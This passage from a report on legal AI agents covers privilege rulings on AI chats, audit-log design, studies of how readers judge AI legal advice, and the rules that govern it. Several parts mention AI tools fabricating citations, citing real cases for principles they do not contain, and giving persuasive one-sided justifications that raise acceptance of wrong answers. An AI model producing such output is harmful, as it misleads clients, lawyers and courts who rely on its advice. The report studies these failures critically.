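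In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) reached a more protective result on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court. Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she was suing demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti rejected the request as late and irrelevant, and held that the work-product doctrine would protect the material anyway. Using ChatGPT did not waive that protection because such programs are "tools, not persons".

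The early rulings that Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes as conflicting differ partly because they involved different law and facts. Sharing information with a third party usually ends attorney-client privilege, but in Patti's account, work-product protection ends only if the disclosure is to an opponent or likely to reach one. Warner was also representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers who played no part in his use of Claude. The judges did disagree on whether an AI system is more like a third party or a piece of software.

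Patti's order also quotes a legal treatise for the point that facts are not privileged, but a chart compiling them may be work product. The quotation concerned the companies' internal investigations, but it bears directly on consultation states because Dana's table is such a chart.

### Later rulings and their limits

Courts issued at least eight opinions on these questions in about four months, according to *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson. Most of the civil rulings it describes were closer to *Warner*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado protected a self-represented person's use of AI but ordered him to name any tool into which he had uploaded confidential information. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court blocked a demand to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT records. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the court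 privately read a company representative's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them, but required a list of every document from the opponent that the representative had shared with ChatGPT.

Expert witnesses receive less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a November ruling in a lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. An expert for the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, had an assistant use GPT-4o to select the documents she would review. Judge Vernon Oliver held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and ordered the group to disclose them by 18 December. The duty to disclose applied even though the team had not kept a complete record of the prompts, and the gaps may leave the group unable to show how the expert's evidence was chosen.

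If Dana uses a public chatbot to prepare her own claim, the courts that follow *Warner* would probably protect her chats. That protection would be less clear if she later hired a lawyer, since she would no longer be her own advocate. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract before any dispute exists could not easily rely on the work-product doctrine, because there is no litigation to prepare for.

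A law firm's own agent is probably better protected. Rakoff remarked that if lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that his ruling left this question open, as well as how to treat lawyers' own use of AI and non-public tools. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some business products that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It suggests setting these up as agents of a company's lawyers, who would oversee their use.

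Commentators disagree about whether *Heppner* was rightly decided. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator should lose privilege too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the grounds that an AI system takes part in a conversation. That describes a consultation agent well, but it is a poor reason to give less protection to people who use an agent because they cannot afford a lawyer. According to Baker Donelson's survey, no appeals court had yet reviewed any of these decisions.

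### Keeping records for a limited time

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to delete records after a fixed period, since nobody can steal or demand a deleted record. But a client may not discover bad advice until years later, after the evidence is gone. In American federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant electronic records, and some laws require logs to be kept for a minimum time. A firm therefore has to set its deletion schedule in advance and suspend it when a dispute arises.

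Deletion needs to cover the model provider's copy as well as the firm's. In *Morgan*, the court allowed the parties to use AI with confidential material only if the provider had agreed not to train on or disclose it, and to delete it on request. The court acknowledged that this condition excludes most cheap consumer tools and may disadvantage people who represent themselves. The deletion requirement also conflicts with using a second log to check the first, because once the provider deletes its copy, nobody can use that copy to find gaps in the firm's log.

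A firm could keep different parts of the record for different periods, such as ten years for version dates and approvals but two for the text of conversations. In year five, an auditor could still check whether the agent had used the right version of section 12, but not whether it had misread "about a year".

### Redaction and smaller records

Redaction lets a firm keep a record but remove names and other sensitive details. But the details that identify a client are often the ones that decide the case. If the firm removed only Dana's name, her employer would still recognise her from her warehouse job, her eleven months of direct employment, her three months through an agency and her complaint about overtime. Removing those facts would protect her better, but an auditor could no longer check the advice. The result on missing fields applies to redaction too, because a rule becomes undecidable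 when a field it requires is missing, whether the agent never recorded it or someone removed it later.

Redaction can also break a hash chain, since the edited text no longer matches its hash. A system can avoid this by hashing each field separately, so an auditor can still verify the remaining fields after someone removes one. The firm has to build this into the log from the beginning.

Zhao recommends that an independent second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. This exposes less information than recording everything and redacting it later, but it works only for questions someone anticipated. If the firm adds a rule about agency work after Dana's case fails, its old records may not contain the fields needed to find other clients with the same problem.

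### Separate access for client, lawyer and regulator

A firm can also keep the full record but limit which parts each person sees. Dana could see her facts, the sources and the open questions, so she could correct a wrong start date. Her lawyer could see everything. A regulator could see version checks, approval times and blocked drafts across many consultations, but no names or conversations.

The limited view would let the regulator notice that a lawyer had approved forty consultations in one afternoon. To establish that Dana's advice was wrong, the regulator would also need her facts, and she might lose the privilege if they were provided. In *In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a hospital company that had given internal audits to the Justice Department could not withhold them from private opponents. Some laws protect disclosures to particular regulators,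 so a firm would have to check whether one applies before sharing privileged records.

Access controls also do not limit what a court can order. The full record still exists, and a judge who finds that no privilege applies can order whoever controls it to produce it. Sterling explicitly excludes the log's confidentiality from the design's guarantees.

### Proving integrity without showing the content

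A firm can use cryptography to prove some things about a record without revealing it. For example, it could send an outside party a hash of its log every evening. The outside party could not read the log from the hash. In a dispute, the firm could disclose Dana's entries and the hashes that link them to the evening's hash. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had changed the entries since that evening.

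An outsider can guess a short entry from its hash. If the entry can only be "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", they can hash all three and see which one matches. To prevent this, the system has to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, and keep that value for later verification.

This method proves only that an entry has not changed since the outsider received the hash. The entry may have been false from the start, and other entries may be missing. If the firm deletes the text, the hash also becomes almost useless as evidence, because nobody can recover the text from it.

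A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that hidden data satisfy a rule. A firm could use one to prove that every provision in its log has a version check with the right date, without revealing the provisions or the clients. *Accountable Algorithms* argued for similar methods in 2017. The technique suits the version rule because a program can test that rule exactly. It cannot show that "about a year" justified a mark of "supported", because someone has to read what Dana wrote to judge that. Nian and colleagues list redaction, controlled access and cryptographic methods as plausible ways to protect privacy, but do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

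## Whether seeing the state helps people judge the advice

Even if a firm keeps a complete record, protects it against changes and lets Dana read her part of it, she may act on wrong advice because nothing in the table looks wrong to her. She may also ignore good advice because two open rows frighten her.

### Two readers who accept the same amount of advice

Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Two readers each accept 80 pieces and reject 20.

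| Reader | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 of 100 |
| Second | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 of 100 |

Only the first reader's trust is anything like calibrated, although a survey would find that both readers trust the agent equally. The second reader accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 80 per cent of the wrong advice, and so can't tell them apart. Accepting everything would give 80 correct judgements, more than the second reader's 68, but would let through all 20 errors.

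A test of calibration must therefore measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they catch wrong advice. Williams (2026) uses both rates in *From Process to Evidence* to analyse New York's court rules on AI, and considers the second the most critical. The first also matters, because Dana loses her claim if she disbelieves correct advice to file.

### Willingness to act on a chatbot's legal advice

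Most of what we know about lay people and legal advice concerns how much they trust it, not whether that trust is well calibrated. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on an online advice forum, and got one short answer to each from ChatGPT and another from a specialist lawyer. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine ChatGPT answers and nine lawyer answers and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each.

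| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice by a small but statistically reliable margin when the source was hidden, but the difference was not statistically reliable when they knew the source. In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart and did only a little better than chance (0.59, where guessing scores 0.5).

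Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right, so the ratings don't show whether the participants' confidence was justified. One question came from a homeowner whose council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer said that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, and that rules on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right and no special case applied, a client who followed ChatGPT would have given up a fence that the law allowed.

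The preference may have had more to do with the style of the answers than with their legal content. ChatGPT's answers were shorter but used more complex language, and the researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They did not test this explanation.

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, held workshops in August 2023 with 20 experts, mostly practising lawyers, law teachers and law students in the United States. The experts read realistic questions from lay people and chose among seven kinds of reply, ranging from a refusal to a recommended action. They generally preferred replies that gave relevant information without a verdict, and few chose to recommend an action. Several complained that the questions left out important facts, and suggested that a chatbot should ask follow-up questions, as lawyers do when they first meet a client.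 They also wanted systems to state their limits and identify the material their answers were based on.

Many of the experts distinguished legal information from legal opinion. They thought an agent could tell Dana that the law requires twelve months' service but should not tell her whether she meets that requirement. A table that lists the elements and her facts would stay within that limit, but marking a row "supported" would be an opinion. These were only the experts' preferences, though, and no client tried either kind of reply. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers, so experts' views may have shifted since 2023.

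### Explanations that persuade

Showing people the reasons for an answer may not correct misplaced trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of research on older AI systems in which explanations made people more likely to follow a system even when it was wrong. One likely reason is that people judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of studying it closely.

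Kim and colleagues tested whether this also applies to language models. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
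| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted the wrong answers even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as calibration requires. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers.

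Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. Among people who received a wrong answer with sources, those who opened one reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people open sources. The links were real and mostly relevant, so the result is weak evidence of how people handle invented citations like those in the State Farm case.

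Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). This modestly supports using a table, which can put "contract began eleven months ago" beside "twelve months' service: supported", whereas a fluent paragraph might separate them by six lines.

Newer studies also examine the reasoning text that models write before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates, 25 per group, to judge answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

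| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures are more favourable to reasoning text than their conclusion that it persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, which fits the one-sided argument better. Arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

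The participants were poor judges of which explanation to believe. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They gave the model's actual reasoning text the lowest rating, 56.5 per cent. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people likewise rated raw reasoning text the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. A developer who asks users which display they prefer may therefore choose the most persuasive one.

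A row marked "supported" that lists only favourable evidence presents a one-sided argument. To show both sides, the row for Dana's service would list the missing payslips and the open legal question alongside her agency months.

### Law students checking court files

Explanations seem to work better when they let people check an answer against evidence than when they describe how the system reasoned. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, draw this lesson from earlier research and suggest using AI where checking an answer is faster than finding one. For example, searching 55 pages for the date of a last payment takes minutes, while checking a quoted line takes seconds. But deciding whether Dana's dismissal was fair may take just as long with the agent's view as without it.

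Worledge and colleagues tested the idea with 66 law students and real debt cases from Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, but the court must first check several legal requirements. One is that the claimant filed within four years of the last payment. The researchers' system marked the parts of each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations linked to pages in the file. This is close to a consultation state that a reader can inspect. Students who could see the AI's marks and quotations did half of the trial's 408 case reviews. The other students worked without them but had the same training and checklist.

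Students with the AI's help judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 26 per cent less time on each. Accuracy rose most, from 78 to 88 per cent, on the last payment and the time limit, which required a long search. The students' confidence hardly changed.

The effect on errors caught was less even.

| Defect in the case | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
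| Should have stopped the judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Claimant asked for too much | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Debtor's address missing or unproven | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

Apart from the excessive claims, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The website also marked as satisfied any requirement a student had not finished within ten minutes, so the slower group may have caught fewer problems than it would have with more time.

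Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some on questions that students working without AI answered correctly. Students with AI were one to three points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh. Overall, the students' checking added little to average accuracy, and the gain was not statistically significant.

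This is the best available evidence that marked requirements with quotations help trained readers. Both groups had a list, so it doesn't measure the value of the list itself, which could be large. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including six with defects that should have stopped them, and Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may have helped even the unaided students do better than the court. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff spend about four. A court file is also easier to review than a consultation, because experts had fixed the right list in advance and there was no client to question.

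Two earlier trials that Worledge and colleagues summarise fit the same pattern. In one, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Pointing readers to the relevant passage therefore seems to help more than restating it. In the other trial, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

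### Readers without legal training

Dana has neither a law degree nor eighty minutes of training. The nearest study of people like her is *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reading tool for Chinese court judgments. The tool shows the facts, evidence and reasoning in a structured view with links to the original text. Sixteen people without legal training read one 14-page theft judgment with the tool and another as an ordinary PDF, then answered questions about each.

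With the tool, readers finished in 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7. They rated their own understanding at 5.45 out of 7, up from 3.95. Their scores on the questions rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that readers felt better informed than that they were. If the same happened with a consultation table, Dana might become more confident without getting better at spotting mistakes. The study could not test that, because it did not ask readers to judge whether a conclusion was wrong.

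The same readers also tried a chatbot alongside a third judgment. Some said they didn't know what to ask because they couldn't tell which points mattered. A list of elements would help, since Dana can't ask about agency time if she doesn't know that length of service matters.

Williams found no research on whether people who represent themselves can assess the quality of AI legal writing. These people also get little practice at it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This is a single survey based on self-reports, and careful students may simply notice more fabrications. But if people do learn to check by encountering fabrications, a client with only one dismissal claim would learn too late to help their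 case.

### Which errors each reader would miss

A lawyer, a client without a lawyer and an outside auditor know different things, so the same table should help each of them notice different errors. The following comparison is inferred from what each reader knows, not from experiments.

| Error | Lawyer | Dana without a lawyer | Outside auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong start date in the table | Catches it by reading the contract | Catches it at once | Catches it if the record includes her words or the contract |
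| Cited decision does not exist | Catches it by looking it up | Could look it up, but may not think to | Catches it with an automated check |
| Real decision does not support the point | Catches it by reading the decision | Probably misses it | Misses it without legal expertise |
| No row for a required element | Catches it if familiar with this area of law | Misses it | Catches it if a correct list exists for comparison |
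| Dana forgot that she signed a resignation form | Probably misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Supervisor approved advice without reading it | May be the one responsible | Cannot see it | May suspect it from the approval times |

The lawyer's advantage depends on opening the sources. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to notice than obvious citation errors. One described AI tools in commercial legal databases that cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain.

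Dana can correct the facts of her case but not the law, so she should see those facts in her own words, with a question such as "Is this the date on your contract?", and not just a column of statuses.

An auditor, unlike the other two, can compare thousands of consultations, but depends heavily on automated checks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested such checks on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. All five models tested struggled with subtler errors. GPT-5, now an old model, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0 per cent implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. An auditor would therefore still need a lawyer to go through the warnings.

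A missing row is the hardest of these errors for a reader to find. Williams argues that nobody can find an omission by reviewing the output, because nothing in it points to what is absent, and that the only way to find it is to redo the work. This argument is weaker for elements that an explicit state lists. For example, the row "twelve months' service: no proof of agency time" shows any reader that a document is missing. Williams's argument still holds for elements that are not on the list, and a tidy table may make the reader less likely to look for them.

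### A trial of the table itself

No published trial appears to have tested whether a visible consultation state helps people judge an agent's advice. Such a trial would start with consultations whose correct answers are known, for example ones based on decided cases and checked by experts. It would assign lawyers and lay people at random to four versions:

- the advice alone;
- the advice with the agent's written reasoning;
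- the advice with a bare list of the legal elements;
- the advice with the full table of facts, sources, marks and open questions.

The bare list would separate the effect of a checklist from that of the agent's marks, which the Los Angeles trial could not do. Some people in the last group should also receive, without knowing it, a table that a model wrote afterwards to justify the advice. If they accept wrong advice more often than people who see no table, the format itself is persuading them.

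The wrong advice should include each kind of error in the comparison above, because an average could hide the fact that a table exposes wrong dates but conceals missing rows. The researchers would record how much right advice people accept, how much wrong advice they catch and how long they take. They could also measure how often people's feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one, as *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) did in an experiment that had people mark the step where they thought a model had gone wrong. In a consultation, this measure would test the reader and the agent together.

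The hardest choice in designing a study is how much of the advice should be wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong so that participants had to stay alert. A good agent would be wrong less often, and a lawyer who has read nineteen sound tables may skim the twentieth. Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance may change over weeks or months of use, and they plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

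A trial with a realistic error rate would also need many more consultations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of errors caught, each group would need to judge about 170 pieces of wrong advice, assuming the judgements are independent. That requires 340 consultations per group if half the advice is wrong, but 3,400 if one piece in twenty is wrong. A large legal aid organisation could supply that many more easily than a university laboratory.

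## What professional rules and AI laws require

If an agent advises Dana privately, neither American ethics rules nor European AI law requires it to show her or her lawyer a table of legal elements. The American rules bind lawyers who use AI. The European Union's AI Act mainly binds the companies that build AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers).

The rules impose four separate duties: to verify the output, to supervise the system, to keep records and to explain. For example, a lawyer can verify advice by looking up every citation without keeping a record of doing so. The table compares the American Bar Association's main opinion on generative AI, two Californian texts and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as they stood in early December 2026.

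| Text | Status | Verify | Supervise | Keep records of the AI's steps | Explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Yes, depending on tool and task | Yes | No | Tell the client in some situations |
| California's 2026 guidance | Advisory | Yes, all outputs | Yes, more for autonomous systems | No | Consider telling the client |
| California's SB 574 | Law from 1 January 2027 | Yes, and personally for court citations | Lawyers may not delegate legal practice to AI | No | Tell the court about AI use |
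| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Provider must ensure appropriate accuracy | A person must be able to step in | Yes, automatically | Instructions for deployers; explanations of some decisions |

### What American lawyers must check

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form their state has adopted. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become AI experts. They must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read every contract in a large set.

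Sampling works better for similar contracts than for consultations, because a detail such as Dana's agency months may decide one client's case and not appear in the next. The opinion also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to rely on it. Robinson, the lawyer in the State Farm case, used such a tool and said she had wrongly believed it checked citations.

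California has dealt with agents more directly. In August 2025, its Supreme Court told the State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, to consider guidance on agents. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presented the resulting guidance, which the bar's trustees approved in May. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations or communicate legal advice without "meaningful attorney supervision and review". This duty becomes stronger as the system becomes more autonomous. The guidance lists client intake among the uses of agents, so it would cover an agent that questions Dana for a law firm.

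The lawyer must also understand how much the agent does without prompting, what data it can access, how it retrieves material, and how it commonly fails. Because models change, the lawyer must reassess the system periodically.

None of these requirements obliges a vendor to expose the consultation state or a firm to log the agent's steps. They may create indirect pressure to do so, because a supervisor can check little from the final advice alone. But the guidance does not define "meaningful", so a firm could decide that reading the final advice is enough.

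The State Bar is also revising the official comments that accompany its binding rules. The first draft would have made lawyers verify every AI output, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The version in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less strict and calls for professional judgement about inputs and outputs in general, and for verification of cited authorities. Consultation closed in August, and any rule change needs the Supreme Court's approval.

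Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the draft rules for never using the term "agentic AI", although the court had asked specifically about agents. The New York State Bar Association has separate guidelines, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October. These guidelines are not binding because the association is voluntary.

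### California's statute on generative AI

SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will be binding. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and they must tell the court when they used it for a document they submit. They may enter confidential information only into systems that restrict access to the lawyer and to authorised people who have a duty to protect it.

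The strictest provision forbids court filings from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, including one from a colleague or an old brief. Robinson's belief that her software had checked the citations would not have satisfied this rule.

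Holland & Knight suggests that reasonable verification of AI output may mean confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point it is cited for. Looking up a citation is free, but Hicks explains that finding out whether a later court has overturned the case usually requires a paid service.

The statute does not require the lawyer to record any of these checks. If a brief cites a real case for something the case does not contain, the judge can't tell from the brief whether the lawyer misread the case or never opened it. The citation rule mentions only lawyers, so it apparently does not apply to people who represent themselves, although they account for most of the decisions in Charlotin's database. These litigants still have to certify that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their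 claims.

### Logging, transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closer to requiring an audit record, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. This is a short period for legal advice, since a client may not discover a mistake for years.

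Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to read its logs. These instructions go to the deployer, such as a court, not to the person whose case it is.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

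A table of elements could help a provider meet all three articles, but none requires one. Article 12 prescribes log fields only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. A legal AI system's log might therefore comply without recording which version of a statute the system used, and then no one could tell from the log whether the system had followed the version rule.

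Article 86 also requires deployers to explain, on request, decisions that significantly affect a person and that they made using the output of certain high-risk systems. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation could describe the procedure accurately but reveal little about what produced the model's output.

### Why private legal advice may fall outside

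The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. JusticeAgent and L4L, which propose verdicts in criminal cases, would probably count as high-risk if someone supplied them to European courts for that purpose. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task like sorting documents.

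The list has no general entry for legal advice. A lawyer who advises Dana is not acting for a court, so an agent built for that work may fall outside the list even if it does the same research as a judge's system. If Dana's employer used an AI system intended for dismissal decisions, that system would normally be high-risk, while the agent that helps her challenge the dismissal would not. An agent that decides on behalf of a public authority who gets free legal help might also be high-risk, if legal aid counts as an essential public service.

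The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

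Some lighter duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have generally had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Firms that use AI must also support their staff's understanding of it, though before the amendment they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. If Dana lived in the EU, a private advice agent would therefore have to tell her that it was an AI system, but not that her third element was still open.

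### Garfield AI, an authorised law firm

England regulates one legal AI service through its rules for law firms. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law Ltd, whose system, Garfield AI, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process.

According to the SRA, the system takes each step only after the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law because it might fabricate cases. Named solicitors are responsible for all its output and anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The regulator also sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and expected closer oversight during the launch phase.

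Client approval gives the client control but is a weak check on legal errors. A business owner can notice that a letter demands the wrong sum but miss a defence the debtor could raise. The ban on case law removes one kind of error. Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services* reports that Garfield's website ruled out advice on the merits of a case, which leaves the client to judge whether the claim is worth bringing.

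In June 2026 the press reported that Garfield had won a trial. According to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, Garfield prepared the witness statements, disclosure filings and trial bundles, and helped a freelance consultant recover £7,000 in unpaid fees. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports the claim that this was the first time an AI law firm had beaten a conventionally represented opponent at trial.

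Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial and that the client paid less than $1,000. The lack of oversight is hard to reconcile with the supervision the SRA described. One possible explanation is that solicitors had moved from checking each case to checking samples, but the named solicitors would still have been responsible. The victory shows that the service can prepare a winning case, but it is little evidence of how often the service's work is right.

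### What Microsoft's Legal Agent shows and disclaims

Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the documentation for a contract-review agent in Word, describes a product with a different division of responsibility.

| | Garfield AI | Microsoft's Legal Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Recovering small business debts | Reviewing and editing contracts |
| Approval | Client approves each step | User reviews edits before approving them |
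| Legal sources | Cannot propose case law | No live legal database; not aware of the jurisdiction by default |
| Professional responsibility | Named solicitors answer for all output | Microsoft tells users to have a qualified professional review all output |
| Oversight or record | Supervision and monitoring by the firm | Tracked changes and comments, but no chat logs |

The Legal Agent shows the user each step of its workflows, links its suggestions to the relevant contract language, and makes its edits as tracked changes that the user can reject. Microsoft also warns that the output may be legally wrong even when it sounds fluent, and that it does not account for recent changes in the law. These warnings help a lawyer meet the duty to understand the tool, but they describe the product in general and don't show which clause it misread in a particular contract.

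Microsoft classes all output as advisory and states that the agent does not give legal advice. It does not keep chat logs or let users download them. Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to soften a limit on liability, and the client complains a year later. A saved draft may still contain the edit and a comment explaining it, but the lawyer's instruction is lost unless someone copied it. If the lawyer accepted the change and kept no earlier draft, the mark showing the edit is lost too. The product therefore gives lawyers more control while they work than evidence for a later audit.

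### Whether the law should require an explicit state

The best reason for requiring a record by law is that most existing duties assume a lawyer is involved. A law firm can refuse to buy an agent that doesn't show its steps, and California's guidance gives it a reason to. Dana can't judge which consumer product asks the right questions, so the seller has little commercial incentive to show her its product's gaps. A required record would let her next adviser find out what went wrong and let a regulator compare products.

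The EU already accepts this reasoning for courts, whose decisions bind people who did not choose the system. Dana, by contrast, can ignore her agent's advice or seek a second opinion, but if wrong advice leads her to miss the deadline, she loses her claim as surely as if a tribunal had rejected it.

The short delays that Aegis added suggest that the computing is cheap, but human review is more expensive. At £120 an hour, one minute of a solicitor's time would use up the whole price of Garfield's £2 letter. The EU's experience also shows that a mandate can be expensive before anyone benefits from it, especially if the technical standards arrive late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment simplified documentation duties for smaller companies. None of this measures the cost of logging a legal consultation, and a duty to keep a record need not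 require a solicitor to read it.

A company may want to protect its prompts, source rankings and expert-written element lists as trade secrets. Showing Dana her own facts and open questions would not reveal the prompts. It would reveal the element list for unfair dismissal, but for a common claim that list mostly restates public law. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a complete set of specialised lists. The law could address this by giving only a regulator access to them.

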